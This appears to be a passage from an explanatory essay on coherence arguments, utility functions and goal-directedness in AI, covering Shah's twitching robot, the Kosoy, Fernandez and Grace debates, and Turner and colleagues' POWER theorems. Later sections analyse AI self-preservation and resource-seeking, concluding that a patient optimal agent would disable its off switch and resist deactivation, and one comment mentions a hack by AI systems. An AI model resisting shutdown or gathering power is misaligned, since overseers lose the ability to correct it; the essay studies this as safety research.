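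Maurice's preferences are circular, yet his explanation makes sense. The usual response is to count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice, so his preferences are no longer circular.

Broome saw that redescribing outcomes in this way can make any circle of preferences consistent, so the requirement of transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because his feelings about each company depend on which other one is on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice.

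Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference. Presumably the pleasure of a trip round the bay is too, but being three hours older is not. Filipović tests the rule on a version of Maurice who would feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then watched a documentary about them at home. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to treat the outcomes as different, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about Fiat are not. If it isn't, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

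The remedy has a further problem when we use it to predict what a machine will do. It works only if the machine cares solely about differences that it is rational to care about, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a highly capable agent to care about almost anything.

James Dreier, in his 1996 article "Rational Preference", allowed outcomes to be divided finely but required more preferences in return. Since Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Dreier thought Maurice could still imagine it. If Maurice finds that he would choose the mountains even with no cowardice involved, his preferences are intransitive after all.

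Some agents can fail Dreier's test, whereas none can fail if options may be divided without limit. But Herb can pass it just by saying that he would take Fiat-when-offered-against-Renault over Volkswagen, and his preferences look no more sensible for it. The test is also of little use when we have only an agent's behaviour to go on, since no behaviour could reveal a preference between options that can never be offered together.

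Filipović proposes that we stop dividing outcomes more finely and accept that transitivity is a rule of reason only in some domains.

### What fixed outcomes rule out

Suppose we fix the list of outcomes before we observe any choices, and the list leaves out sunburn, memories and rejected alternatives. Three cities form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of strict preference. Two are circles, and the other six correspond to the six possible rankings of the cities. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3,628,800 fit a ranking. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would have about one chance in 9.7 million of being consistent. The claim that an agent maximises a utility function over these ten outcomes is therefore strong, and easy to refute if it is false.

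Hammond's argument for consistency doesn't require the traveller to pay any fares. He assumes that the results of an agent's behaviour depend only on which results are attainable, not on the order in which decisions arise. He also assumes that an agent at a later decision chooses as it would if that decision stood alone. Suppose a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Jose, San Jose to San Francisco and San Francisco to Berkeley, and picks Berkeley when all three are on offer. If the choice is split into two stages, the traveller can either settle in San Jose at once or go on to choose between Berkeley and San Francisco. At the second stage the traveller picks San Francisco, so Berkeley is no longer the result, although the same three cities were attainable. The same conflict arises whichever city the traveller picks from the three, because the traveller prefers one of the others to it and the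 second stage can offer that pair.

Hammond's conditions exclude circles, but he notes that an agent can satisfy them while maximising a very unreasonable preference ordering.

### Shoppers with a budget

Economists have been testing shoppers' choices for consistency for decades, with baskets of goods as the outcomes. Take a shopper who has $8 to spend on tea and coffee each week. In the first week, tea costs $2 a packet and coffee costs $1, and the shopper buys four packets of tea. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four packets of coffee.

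No utility function that increases with the quantity of each drink fits both purchases. In the first week, the shopper chose the tea even though four packets of coffee would have cost $4, leaving $4 for more of either drink. So the shopper must value four packets of tea above four of coffee. In the second week, the shopper chose the coffee when the tea would have cost $4, which implies the reverse.

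In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat published a test of whether a finite list of purchases fits a utility function. One basket is revealed at least as good as another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function that gives more utility to larger baskets fits the list exactly when no chain of these comparisons leads from a basket X to a basket Y that the shopper bought when X was strictly cheaper. If one such function fits, so does one that is also continuous and has diminishing returns.

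Equivalently, a shopper passes the test if and only if we can assign each purchase a utility level U and a positive number λ, the value of an extra dollar at the time, so that any two purchases s and t satisfy Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(cost of basket s at t's prices − amount spent at t). For the tea and coffee, this requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 4λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 4λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −4(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

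The test depends on assumptions that the shopper may not share. One is that more is better. Without it, a function that gives every basket the same value would fit any purchases. The test depends just as much on a fixed list of goods. This shopper bought the more expensive drink both times, and may enjoy being seen to do so. If "expensive tea" and "cheap tea" are different goods, the inconsistency disappears, as it did for Maurice.

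A pass is weak evidence if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how easy the test is to pass by simulating shoppers who choose at random within their budgets and counting how many fail. In the tea and coffee example, suppose a random shopper spends the whole $8 each week, and the share spent on tea is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The shopper fails only by spending more than two thirds of the money on the more expensive drink in both weeks. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, so eight in nine random shoppers look like utility maximisers.

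More observations make the test much harder to pass. With n weeks at each set of prices, the chance of failure is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)², which is about 75% for five weeks at each and 97% for ten. The failure rate also depends on how the shopper chooses at random. If the shopper tosses a coin each week and spends everything on one drink, the failure rate over the first two weeks is 25% instead of 11%.

### Grouping histories and asking about other choices

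Shops work as a test because economists roughly agree on what counts as a good. For AI in general, one proposal for rescuing Yudkowsky's argument is to group histories together if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Each group then counts as one outcome, and a utility function must give every history in it the same value. The exact pattern of static on a television can't affect that value, because nobody designs or selects machines to produce a particular pattern.

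This restores some content, though perhaps less than the argument needs. Some tourists enjoy round trips, so a division fine enough for every optimiser must still distinguish a pleasant loop from a day at home. The traveller who likes the loop therefore remains consistent. We could use a coarser division for a particular machine. If the makers of a delivery van care only about parcels, time and money, then by their standards a lap of the bay is a pure loss. But someone has to find out what the makers care about, so the conclusion no longer follows from mathematics alone.

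The theory also gets content from the choices the agent would have made in other circumstances. One lap shows only three decisions, and many utility functions agree on those three but differ on others. A traveller who values the completed loop at $200 would refuse it at $70 a leg, because the fares would total $210. The same traveller would not pay for the first leg if the road from San Jose to Berkeley were closed, making the loop impossible. Someone who really preferred San Jose to San Francisco by $50 would still buy that ticket. If the agent is a computer program, we can often run such tests directly by putting copies of it in situations the original never faced.

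The tests help only if some outcomes recur in different situations. If a closed road makes every later outcome a new one, we can't learn anything from the traveller's refusal about the value of the old ones, which is the same problem we had with Herb and his Fiat shares.

Bales concludes that modelling AGI as an expected utility maximiser requires restricting the utility functions we may attribute to it, and that the restriction has to be plausible for AGI. We might derive one from present training methods, if AGI descends from them, or from general considerations, such as the possibility that capable agents have relatively simple utility functions because these take less computation. Either way, we first need substantial knowledge of the machines, which the appeal to coherence seemed to make unnecessary.

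## A twitching robot that maximises utility

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a construction that finds a utility function for any behaviour. Its best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. The post doesn't specify how the robot works, but in the comments Shah adopted a reader's suggestion of a random number generator connected to the motors. Such a robot doesn't calculate utilities or predict what its twitches will do. Shah also describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and one that follows a table listing a randomly generated action for every possible history.

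None of these agents seems to be aiming at anything, yet each maximises a utility function. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for an action. Then

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of these values over all time steps. The agent earns 1 at every step by definition, and no action can earn more than 1, so no other behaviour does better.

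The definition requires a fact about what the agent would do after each history. A robot that uses an ordinary random number generator meets this requirement, because the generator is a program that always computes the same output from the same starting number. If the robot used a truly random physical source instead, we could count the source's output as part of the history, and the history would again determine the action.

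### A check on three steps

Suppose the robot can twitch (T) or stay still (S), and the world lasts for three steps. Nothing else happens, so a history is the list of actions so far. We run the generator for every history and find that the robot twitches at the first step and stays still at the second, whatever it did at the first. At the third step it stays still after TT and twitches after TS, ST or SS. Its actual behaviour is therefore T, S, T. The values of U for all eight sequences are as follows.

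| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, S, T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| T, S, S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| T, T, S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S, S, T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S, T, T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S, S, S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S, T, S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's own sequence has a higher total than any other. But there are seven histories after which it may have to act, and with two actions for each there are 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, each of which maximises its own version of U. The function only restates the policy, so we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do, and the robot doesn't use it.

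### When the world can end early

The check relied on every sequence lasting equally long. Suppose instead that twitching at the first step snaps a cable and ends the world, while staying still lets the world run for all three steps. The robot twitches and earns a total of 1. It no longer maximises U, because staying still at the first step and then taking the listed actions would earn 2.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, had already used the construction, and one of its authors pointed out the problem in a comment on Shah's post. In the earlier version, the agent earns 1 at a step only if its whole history so far belongs to a set H, which contains the histories that the policy can produce, so it earns nothing after its first departure from the policy. Staying still at the first step gives a total of 0, while twitching gives 1. More generally,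 an agent that first departs at step k earns a total of k − 1, while one that follows the policy earns at least k. Shah replied that he had been assuming a world that never ends, where either version works.

The correction has a small drawback. Suppose a jammed motor keeps the robot still at the first step. What the robot does next, which is to stay still and then twitch, is the only optimal continuation under the original U. Under the corrected function, every continuation has zero utility, so anything the robot did after the jam would count as optimal.

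### What the function has to take into account

Shah's function depends on the agent's actions and on the history. If we take away either, some behaviours no longer fit.

Suppose a utility function can depend only on states, and the state records only whether a lamp is on. Twitching doesn't affect the lamp, so every sequence of twitches has the same value. The robot maximises this function, but so does any other machine that doesn't affect the lamp. If we added the robot's battery charge to the state and preferred a low charge, since twitching uses power, an agent with that preference would switch on a heater instead of twitching.

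A commenter suggested that coherence arguments are really about this setting, in which the state contains no log of actions. Shah asked in reply why an AI system would have preferences over states of the world at all. He thought there were reasons to expect something like this. But an argument that depends on such a reason no longer rests on coherence alone.

If the function can depend on the current action as well as the current state, but not on how the agent reached that state, it is called a Markov reward. A Markov reward can make any policy that depends only on the present state the only optimal one, by giving a reward of 1 for the action the policy selects in each state and 0 for any other. It can't do this for our robot, which twitches at step one and stays still at step two although the lamp hasn't changed. A reward that is higher for one action favours that action both times. If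 both actions get the same reward, every behaviour is optimal, including the robot's.

This limitation also affects tasks that people might want done. Suppose a cleaning machine alternates between a kitchen and a hall and uses a red or a blue cloth in each. Its owner wants the same colour in both rooms and doesn't mind which. A Markov reward gives p for red and q for blue in the kitchen, and r for red and s for blue in the hall. Over one round, the two acceptable policies receive p + r and q + s, and the two unacceptable ones receive p + s and q + r. Each pair adds up to p + q + r + s, so the acceptable policies can't both receive more than both of the others, whatever the values. Discounting later rounds doesn't help, because it multiplies the kitchen's rewards by one factor and the hall's by another, and the two sums remain equal.

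David Abel and colleagues studied such problems in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), where a task could be specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes some that no Markov reward can express. The cleaner's task is easy to express with a reward that depends on history, which can be 1 whenever the cloth matches the previous one. Adding the previous colour to the state also works, but the state then includes a record of the past.

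### Twitching and trying to twitch

One reader worried that a twitching robot might still be a threat. It could no longer twitch if it broke down, so it might seize resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that this would be true of a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible, but not of a robot whose motors were connected to random numbers. If that robot broke, he said, it would stop moving, and it must then have been maximising a function that gave utility 1 to its breaking at that exact moment.

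Another commenter proposed a utility function for a robot that twitches at every step. The first twitch is worth 1, and each later twitch is worth a third as much as the one before. At every step, all later twitches together are worth half as much as the present one, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. An agent with this function therefore never gives up a twitch to make itself safer.

Whether the robot repairs itself depends on how much it discounts future twitches. Suppose it has a 50% chance of breaking for good after this step unless it spends the step on repairs instead of twitching. If each twitch is worth 0.9 times the one before, all the later twitches together are worth 9 times the current one. Repairing gives up one twitch and gains 4.5 on average, so the robot repairs itself. If each twitch is worth a third of the one before, the average gain is only 0.25, so the robot twitches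 and risks breaking. Both utility functions are consistent with a robot that twitches for ever in a world where nothing breaks.

Even the impatient agent might become dangerous if something stopped it from twitching. It would then lose nothing by doing other things, and would do whatever got its motors working again soonest. The robot with the random number generator would not react to being stopped.

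### What Shah concluded

Shah argued against inferring that an agent has goals from the fact that it is intelligent. The inference uses coherence arguments to conclude that a superintelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, then adds that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. This last step fails because every machine, including the twitching robot, is an expected utility maximiser, so being one can't be enough to make a machine dangerous.

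In a later comment, he interpreted the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a result about how compactly we can describe an agent's choices. The panel of ten light switches has 1,024 states, so describing an agent's choice between every pair of states would take 523,776 entries. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking with 1,024 entries is enough. Adding lotteries creates infinitely many more choices, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, 1,024 numbers still describe them all.

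Shah also gave a quick test of whether the conclusion that AI is dangerous could come from the theorem. A superintelligent agent should be no less dangerous in a universe without chance, where it could predict everything perfectly. The theorem's axioms about probability would have nothing to apply to there, leaving roughly the requirement that the agent's preferences be transitive. Shah found it very hard to believe that transitivity alone could show that an AI would kill everyone.

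Limiting the argument to intelligent machines would exclude the twitching robot, which is stupid, but it wouldn't show that intelligent machines have goals. Shah imagines a robot with a component that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but has no influence on what the robot does. If we say this robot isn't intelligent because it doesn't act on its knowledge, we have made having goals part of the definition of intelligence. Shah fully agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and the original inference was meant to work without such facts.

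A related objection is that most random policies are physically impossible. With two actions per step, a table covering 300 steps would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physical limits therefore rule out a table whose entries are all independent, but they don't on their own rule out aimless behaviour, because a random number generator fits on an ordinary chip.

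Shah also points out that an observer can always describe a system as an "expected utility maximiser" by attributing some utility function to it. But if the system contains an explicit utility function and computes which action maximises it, Shah expects it to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time. The function has to be fairly simple for anyone to have written it down, and simple functions seem to him especially likely to produce such behaviour.

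Shah makes a similar point about the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster. If the right function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, mistakenly giving 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe would not be terrible. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about some broad concept, and he calls these "a very rarefied, particular distribution of utility functions". His example is favourable, though, because an equally small mistake could give 1 to a history in which everybody dies, and the agent would be indifferent between that history and the good ones.

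Shah left open the possibility that advanced AI will have goals. He listed a second argument, that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents, and left it for his next post. He later wrote that he had come to think deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to AGI, and that this made him more inclined to expect powerful systems to be goal-directed. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat actions that led to a high score, and "deep" means that the system is a large neural network. He still didn't think it was clear that this kind of training produces goals.

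### Agents already assumed to have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical models of AI agents, accepted Shah's core argument in a review of the post but thought he had misread his opponents. In her reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that has goals and uses coherence to show that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that claim, because the claim only covers agents that already have goals.

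Kosoy cared mainly about agents with goals because she saw them as both the main source of danger and the most direct protection against it. Defending the world against a hostile AI would take elaborate long-term plans, perhaps including a drastic reorganisation of society, and the ability to produce such plans is almost what "goal-directed" means. She agreed that the statement "it maximises some utility function" is empty by itself, and took this as a reason to look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

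Shah responded to the charge of misreading by saying that what Yudkowsky meant doesn't much matter, because people come away from Yudkowsky's talks and essays believing the stronger claim. Shah also denied wanting to do without goal-directed AI altogether, and wasn't sure he had ever held that view.

They still disagreed about planning. Shah pointed to Google Maps, which finds good routes but doesn't try to preserve itself or gather resources. A more capable system might likewise produce plans for people to carry out. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within the world model its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own, and any good enough model would show that survival and resources are useful. She also thought it made little difference who carries out the plan, because a person who follows it blindly is an extension of the machine, and a person who understands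 it could just as well let the machine carry it out.

Her argument about general intelligence shows that such a system would know that resources are useful. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on how it chooses its outputs, which was the point of Shah's robot with the disconnected predictor. But a planning system has value only if people use its plans, and a plan that gathers resources has the same effects whoever thought of it.

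### When the utility function is a useful description

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez grants that every object maximises some utility function, and asks when it is a good idea to describe an object that way. We can predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would play if we wanted to win. This approach is useless for the twitching robot, because we would have to know its twitches already to state the function they maximise. Fernandez compares explaining the robot's behaviour with such a function to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

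Fernandez makes the idea more precise by comparing the lengths of computer programs that predict the robot's behaviour. One program prints "twitch" repeatedly. A second contains a model of the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and selects the one with the highest utility. The second is much longer and predicts no better. If the pattern of twitches is complicated, the first program has to be longer, but Fernandez claims it will stay shorter than the second as long as the twitches don't look purposeful. He suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. The choice of programming language can change the lengths by at most a fixed amount.

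Fernandez uses this definition to reconnect coherence with danger. If we know a system's utility function better than we know its specific behaviour, we can often predict what it will do best by imagining what we would do with the same goal. We would usually want computing power, an accurate model of our surroundings and assurance that nobody will switch us off. Fernandez expects most systems worth modelling this way to seek those things too. He also expects this to be the best way for us to model most systems more intelligent than we are, though he defers the argument for that.

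Whether an agent wants more computing power may depend on whether its utility function values states of the world or actions. Suppose a function gives utility 1 to the exact state of the world that the robot's twitches will produce, and 0 to every other state. If we give this function to an agent without telling it how to reach that state, Fernandez thinks the agent would want more computing power to work out which actions lead there. Shah's U assigns value directly to actions, so an agent that maximises it only has to perform the next twitch on the list, which doesn't require the extra computing power.

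Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues some goal, and several of his relatives talk about theirs that way. He asked whether they should worry that their laptops will take over the world. The example works against the observer-dependent version of the definition but not the shortest-program version, because a laptop's shortest description doesn't change with its owner's knowledge. Another commenter added that a mouse plainly behaves like an agent without being dangerous, so the danger must depend on how powerfully a system optimises as well as whether it does.

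Both versions have a practical difficulty. To find out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximiser, we would have to work out what it does or study how it is built. One commenter noted that if we could do either, we could probably find out directly whether it would deceive us. Shah regarded Fernandez's post as compatible with his own. He wanted people to base their arguments about risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and Fernandez had done that.

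### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace makes two objections to Shah's argument in an essay for AI Impacts. One is that he writes about what coherence strictly implies, while forecasts are about what is probable. Coherence could leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more common than others.

An agent can also look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. Grace imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to stay parked. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the driver set off. We expect the second car to move eventually, once the couple has settled the quarrel. A twitching creature might similarly have real preferences that conflict. If it can notice the conflict and change itself, its behaviour will change, even though some utility function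 fits what it is doing now.

Her more realistic example is an assistant program that manages a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week, agrees to upgrade to $7 a week for extra morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner ends up paying $6 a week without the classes, a dollar more than the original price. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of actions. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these inconsistently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program without the fault would have an advantage.

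Grace thinks that such repairs usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that trades red balls for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably end up valuing a red ball at, say, twelve blue ones, and is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. The repaired agent wants much the same things as before and wastes less in pursuing them. Few starting points would lead to an agent like the twitching robot, especially if AI systems start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks.

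She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still violate the axioms in well-known experiments. She also sees no obvious way for coherence arguments to apply to something that has no preferences, only a tendency to move in certain ways.

In the discussion under the AI Impacts essay, Shah accepted most of this. He and Grace agreed to distinguish weakly having goals, meaning having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from strongly having them, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence can push an agent from weakly having goals towards strongly having them. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model of the time, cared about anything.

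Grace then summarised the debate in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). It concludes that coherence arguments don't imply that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed. They do suggest some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in a system that is already slightly goal-directed. Shah said it looked good to him. This pressure doesn't apply to the twitching robot, but it probably does apply to a machine whose makers want it to be useful.

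### Preferences defined by behaviour

In the same discussion, Ngo built on Shah's argument to object to Grace. If we define a utility function purely by what an agent does, the definition fits every agent and is uninformative. Grace avoids this by referring to preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she explains those preferences through behaviour too, by their tendency to produce certain actions across a range of circumstances. Ngo sympathised, since cognitive science can't yet do better. He concluded that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to be an expected utility maximiser, so the claim that weak goals tend to grow into strong ones is neither true nor false as it stands.

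He compared utility with the health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why it is good to have more. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't mean they have health points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, used the same comparison to argue the other side. He imagined someone proving that doctors deciding whom to treat first do best if they assign each patient health points, and that similar injuries take away similar numbers of points from different people. He thought this would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that it might help doctors set priorities, but thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways. He thought people who use utility functions to think about how to build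 AGI are in the designer's position.

Adam Shimi, who has written about how to define goal-directedness, suggested keeping utility functions but restricting which ones count. A function that encodes only one exact history doesn't look like a goal, so we might exclude it using some assumptions about how agents think. Ngo warned that researchers had spent decades trying to translate the concepts in a mind into formal symbols and failed badly.

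On this issue Shah was closer to Ngo than to Grace. In his post, he considers defining a preference as what the agent would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. He objects that this definition could also apply to a thermostat or a rock. If we say a rock can't choose, he argues, we need an account of choosing that includes AI but excludes rocks. He acknowledges that his own use of "goal-directed" relies on intuition.

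### The 2026 exchange

In 2026 a commenter under Shah's post argued that Shah had missed how coherence arguments work in practice. The commenter said that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later results will penalise an agent that loses resources by trading in circles, and that natural selection does the same to animals. An agent could have an enormous preference for histories that contain such circles, but the commenter argued that training would remove it.

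The commenter gave the example of a hack by AI systems involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said that agents with many arbitrary preferences about histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

Another commenter replied that the case for danger has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that has to be stated. The second is that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek survival and resources. Shah's point was only that we can't leave out the first part, because some desires don't lead an agent to seek survival or resources, however competently it satisfies them. For instance, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment. Developers train AI systems on the results they achieve, which is a good reason to include the first part, but the objector had used that reason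 without acknowledging that the argument had been missing it.

This commenter strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that they will, and the commenter thought this gave people trying to make AI safe an important opportunity.

A third participant called the title of Shah's post false, arguing that developers now roughly do train for reward and that this is enough for the argument to work. The reply was that coherence normally means doing well as judged by the agent's own preferences, whatever they are about. If we redefine coherence as being effective at bringing about future outcomes, goal-directed behaviour does follow, but mostly because the new definition already includes it.

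The appeal to training rules out the twitching robot as a forecast, since random movements would score badly on almost any task. But it does not rule out all incoherent-looking behaviour, because what training removes depends on what the developers score. Training would stop a delivery van from driving round the bay if the van lost points for using fuel, but would teach it to circle all day if its score rose with every mile. In the second case, training would strengthen the habit that coherence was supposed to eliminate.

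## Random values for the states of a small world

Shah's construction starts with a behaviour and finds a utility function that fits it. We can instead draw a utility function at random and work out how an agent that maximises it would behave. This is easiest in a world with only a few states, each with its own random value.

Suppose a household robot has just started up. It can shut down permanently or drive to a junction. From the junction it can go into the kitchen, the library or the cellar, and it never leaves the room it picks. This is an example of a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Like a Markov reward, these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. In this example, every probability is 0 or 1.

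We give each state an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and assume that the robot maximizes its average reward in the long run. The rewards of the start and the junction then don't matter, because the robot spends at most one step in each. It compares the rewards for being off and for being in each of the three rooms, and goes to the state with the highest.

The rewards of the four states are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best in one draw out of four. In the other three, one of the rooms is best and the robot drives to the junction, although it is no more likely to choose any particular room than to shut down.

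We can also calculate the robot's average long-run reward. The chance that n such numbers are all below x is xⁿ, so the chance that the best of them is above x is 1 − xⁿ. The average value of the best number is the area under this curve from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for one number, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A robot at the junction can therefore expect a long-run reward of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a robot that is off.

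An impatient robot shuts down more often. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The robot compares the reward for being off with a weighted average of two other rewards, giving weight 1 − γ to the junction's and γ to the best room's. It shuts down with probability 1/2 − γ/4, which is 50% if only the next step counts (γ = 0), 37.5% if γ is 0.5 and 27.5% if γ is 0.9.

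### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this kind of calculation into a general theory. Rohin Shah was one of the authors. They took up the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent in a given state would do on average if its reward function were random:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

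Here R is the random reward function, and V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R earns from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. For the household robot, being off has a POWER of 1/2 and being at the junction has a POWER of 3/4, whatever the value of γ. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so driving to the junction seeks more POWER than shutting down.

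POWER depends on how much time an agent can spend in each state, as well as on how many states it can reach. Turner and colleagues discuss a state where the agent can either stay or alternate with a neighbouring state where it can't stay. If the agent could stay in either state, the POWER would be 2/3. But it can spend only every other step in the neighbouring state, so for a very patient agent the POWER is 7/12.

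Patience also affects which places are powerful. Suppose a robot in a corridor of five squares can stay put or move to an adjacent square. If only the next step counts, a robot at the end has two options and a POWER of 2/3, while a robot in the middle has three options and a POWER of 3/4. If only the long run counts, every square has a POWER of 5/6, because the robot can reach all five squares from anywhere. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1. A patient agent therefore gains or loses hardly any POWER by making a move it can undo in one step.

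Optimal agents do not always seek POWER, even though POWER measures the ability to do well. The link between the two can look true by definition, and in an earlier post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened one of his own claims because a relationship he had shown between them was "a bit tautological". Suppose three rooms lie in a row, connected by one-way doors. A robot can enter at the first or second room, and in any room it can stay or move on to the next. Entering at the first room keeps three rooms available, for a long-run POWER of 3/4, while entering at the second keeps only two, for a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first room is the best of the three in only a third of random draws of the rooms' values. In the other two thirds, entering there wastes a step, so a robot that is patient but still minds a small delay goes straight to the second room. Turner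 and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to prove that the action with more POWER need not be optimal more often.

### What "most reward functions" means

So far we have assumed that the rewards are independent and evenly spread. Turner and colleagues don't need this assumption for their main results, because they define "most" by rearranging the rewards of any given function.

Suppose the robot's reward is 0.9 for being off, 0.7 for being in the cellar, 0.5 for the library and 0.2 for the kitchen, so it shuts down. We can assign these four numbers to the four states in 24 ways. Being off gets the 0.9 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

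The proof works by swapping states. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, exchanging the rewards for being off and being in the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favor going to the junction as favor shutting down. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the arrangements of a reward function, which the action with more options can tie but never lose. They prove a similar result for probability distributions over reward functions. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping two states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so it has only one arrangement. The action with more options is then at least as likely to be best under that distribution.

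Every arrangement counts equally, however unlikely anybody is to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If the robot's owner wants it off at night and gives a reward of 1 for being off, the fact that 18 of the 24 rearrangements would keep it awake does not affect what the robot does.

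### Conditions on the environment

The swap works only if the environment has the right symmetry. For an action to be optimal for most reward functions at every level of patience, the futures it allows must include a copy of the futures the alternative allows, with some pairs of states exchanged. The agent must also have no other way of reaching the states involved. These conditions are hard to satisfy. Even our household robot fails them, because it has to stop at the junction on its way to a room but not on its way to shutting down.

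The condition is much easier to meet if only the long run counts, because we then compare only the states or cycles of states in which the agent could end up. If one set of these contains a copy of another and neither overlaps with the remaining possibilities, then ending up in the larger set is at least as good for most reward functions. The three rooms contain three copies of the off state, so the result applies to our robot.

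So a patient agent usually won't end up in any one state named in advance, provided there are at least two others where it could stay. This applies both to a particular spot on the library floor and to being off. The robot can drive over the spot and carry on, but it can't leave the off state, so to avoid ending up there it has to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If going left means immediate death and going any other way leaves thousands of possible endings, most reward functions favour not going left, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

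Chance can break the symmetry, because if the robot's wheels slip with a different probability in each doorway, no room's options are an exact copy of another's. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

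### What a sampled agent does

In three draws out of four, our robot goes to one arbitrary room and stays there. Like the paperclip maximiser, it avoids shutdown. If its owner had a 1% chance each day of switching it off, it would certainly end up off eventually, so a robot that prefers any of the rooms to being off would first disable the switch. The one step this takes makes no difference in the long run. Turner and colleagues likewise conclude that patient agents in general would usually stop us from deactivating them if they could.

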